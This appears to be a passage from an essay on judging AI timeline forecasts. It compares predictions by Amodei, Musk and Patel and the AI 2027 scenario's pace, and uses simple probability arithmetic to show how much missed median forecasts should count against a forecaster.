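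The pace may not hold. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. Allowing for this moved their projected takeoff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The error in November was in the other direction. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Nineteen months after publication, it had reached a level the scenario reaches after about 24 months, which is roughly 1.3 times the scenario's pace. In August, AI's contribution to research speed had been among the measures furthest behind.

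### How much a missed forecast should count

Forecasts of a few years can be checked soon, and some people have repeated theirs so often that they are accused of always saying the same thing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a common example. In August 2023 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that something like human-level AI could be two or three years away. In January 2025 he again spoke of powerful capabilities within two to three years. Taken at face value, his forecast date moved 17 months later, which is the same as the time between the two statements.

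However, the two statements concerned different levels of ability. In 2023 he described a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, which chatbots have arguably since managed. In January 2025, according to Gizmodo, he expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The number of years remaining stayed the same, but the target was much harder, so his forecast had shifted toward faster progress.

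His forecasts also differ in the kind of date they give. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which is an earliest date, so reaching the end of 2026 without AGI would not prove him wrong. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is easier to judge because it sets a deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, restates it precisely enough to test, and argues that it will probably be false. By December 2026, the deadline was only weeks or months away.

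Suppose that a forecast like these is a median and does fail. With a constant hazard rate, the chance that an event with a median wait of M years has not happened after t years is

2^(−t/M)

When a forecaster gives a median of three years, there is a 50% chance that the event will take longer, even if the forecast is exactly right. How much three years without the event should count against that forecast depends on which forecast it is compared with. Someone whose median was 20 years gave a 90% chance to three years without the event. If both forecasters seemed equally credible at the start, the three-year forecaster should now have 36% of the credence and the 20-year forecaster 64%. No other rival could gain much more, because even someone certain that the event would not happen in those three years would have given that outcome 100%, twice the three-year forecaster's 50%.

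Repeated misses count against a forecaster, but less than their number suggests. If someone says "three years" every January for nine years, seven of the forecasts have come due by the end. Those seven forecasts overlap, though, and cover only three separate three-year periods. If each period has a 50% chance of a miss, the chance of missing all seven forecasts is 1 in 8, rather than the 1 in 128 it would be if they were independent.

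For Amodei, we can read "two to three years" as a median of 2.5 years and assume, unfairly, that he meant the harder target all along. About 3.3 years passed between August 2023 and December 2026. Even if his forecast was right, there was a 40% chance that such AI would not exist by then.

Elon Musk has a much worse record on self-driving cars. In December 2015 he said that Teslas would be fully autonomous in about two years, and he has made similar promises nearly every year since, usually for the same year or the next. Forecast windows this short barely overlap, so nearly every year is a separate failure. Even if each promise was only a median forecast of one year, meaning a 50% chance of success within that year, the chance of no success from the end of 2015 to the end of 2024 was 1 in 512.

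A missed forecast also counts more against a forecaster who was more confident. One who was 90% sure can lose up to a factor of ten in credibility, compared with a factor of two for one who was 50% sure. Gizmodo reports that Musk was "100%" sure AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, so if that doesn't happen, bad luck can't explain the miss.

Less confident forecasts deserve more patience than they usually get. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of scored forecasts, marks as false a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Forecasts made at 60% should fail two times in five. As Todd notes, AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, about nine months after the deadline.

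Todd's rule of thumb is to assume that when leaders of AI companies say something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18 months. This would have worked well over the previous year and a half. On the scenario measure, that range is a pace of 33% to 100%. The rule suggests that their short forecasts are somewhat too early but still useful.

### A revision in mixed units

In November 2026, Patel (2026) revised his forecast for superintelligence in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in the year, he writes, he would probably have said it was "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come as early as 2027.

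The old forecast is a length of time and the new one is a date, so one has to be converted before they can be compared. "The better part of a decade" could mean anything from just over five years to eight or nine. Five years from spring 2026 is 2031, and eight years is 2034. "By 2030" could mean before 2030 begins or before it ends, which was 3.1 or 4.1 years away when he wrote.

| Reading | Old date | New date | Change in date | Years remaining | Ratio |
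|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | spring 2031 | end of 2030 | −0.3 | 5 → 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Largest change | spring 2034 | start of 2030 | −4.3 | 8 → 3.1 | 0.4 |

Patel's date moved earlier by somewhere between a few months and more than four years. The larger figures are more likely, given his wording. "At least" makes the old forecast a lower limit, and "by" makes the new one an upper limit, so his best guesses were probably further apart than the limits are. Because the date moved earlier, the net update is negative under every baseline.

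Patel's old forecast is also a recollection. In November he wrote down what he thinks he would have said in the spring, after three months in which, by his own account, his views had changed a great deal. A dated forecast recorded at the time would have shown both how large the change was and when it began.
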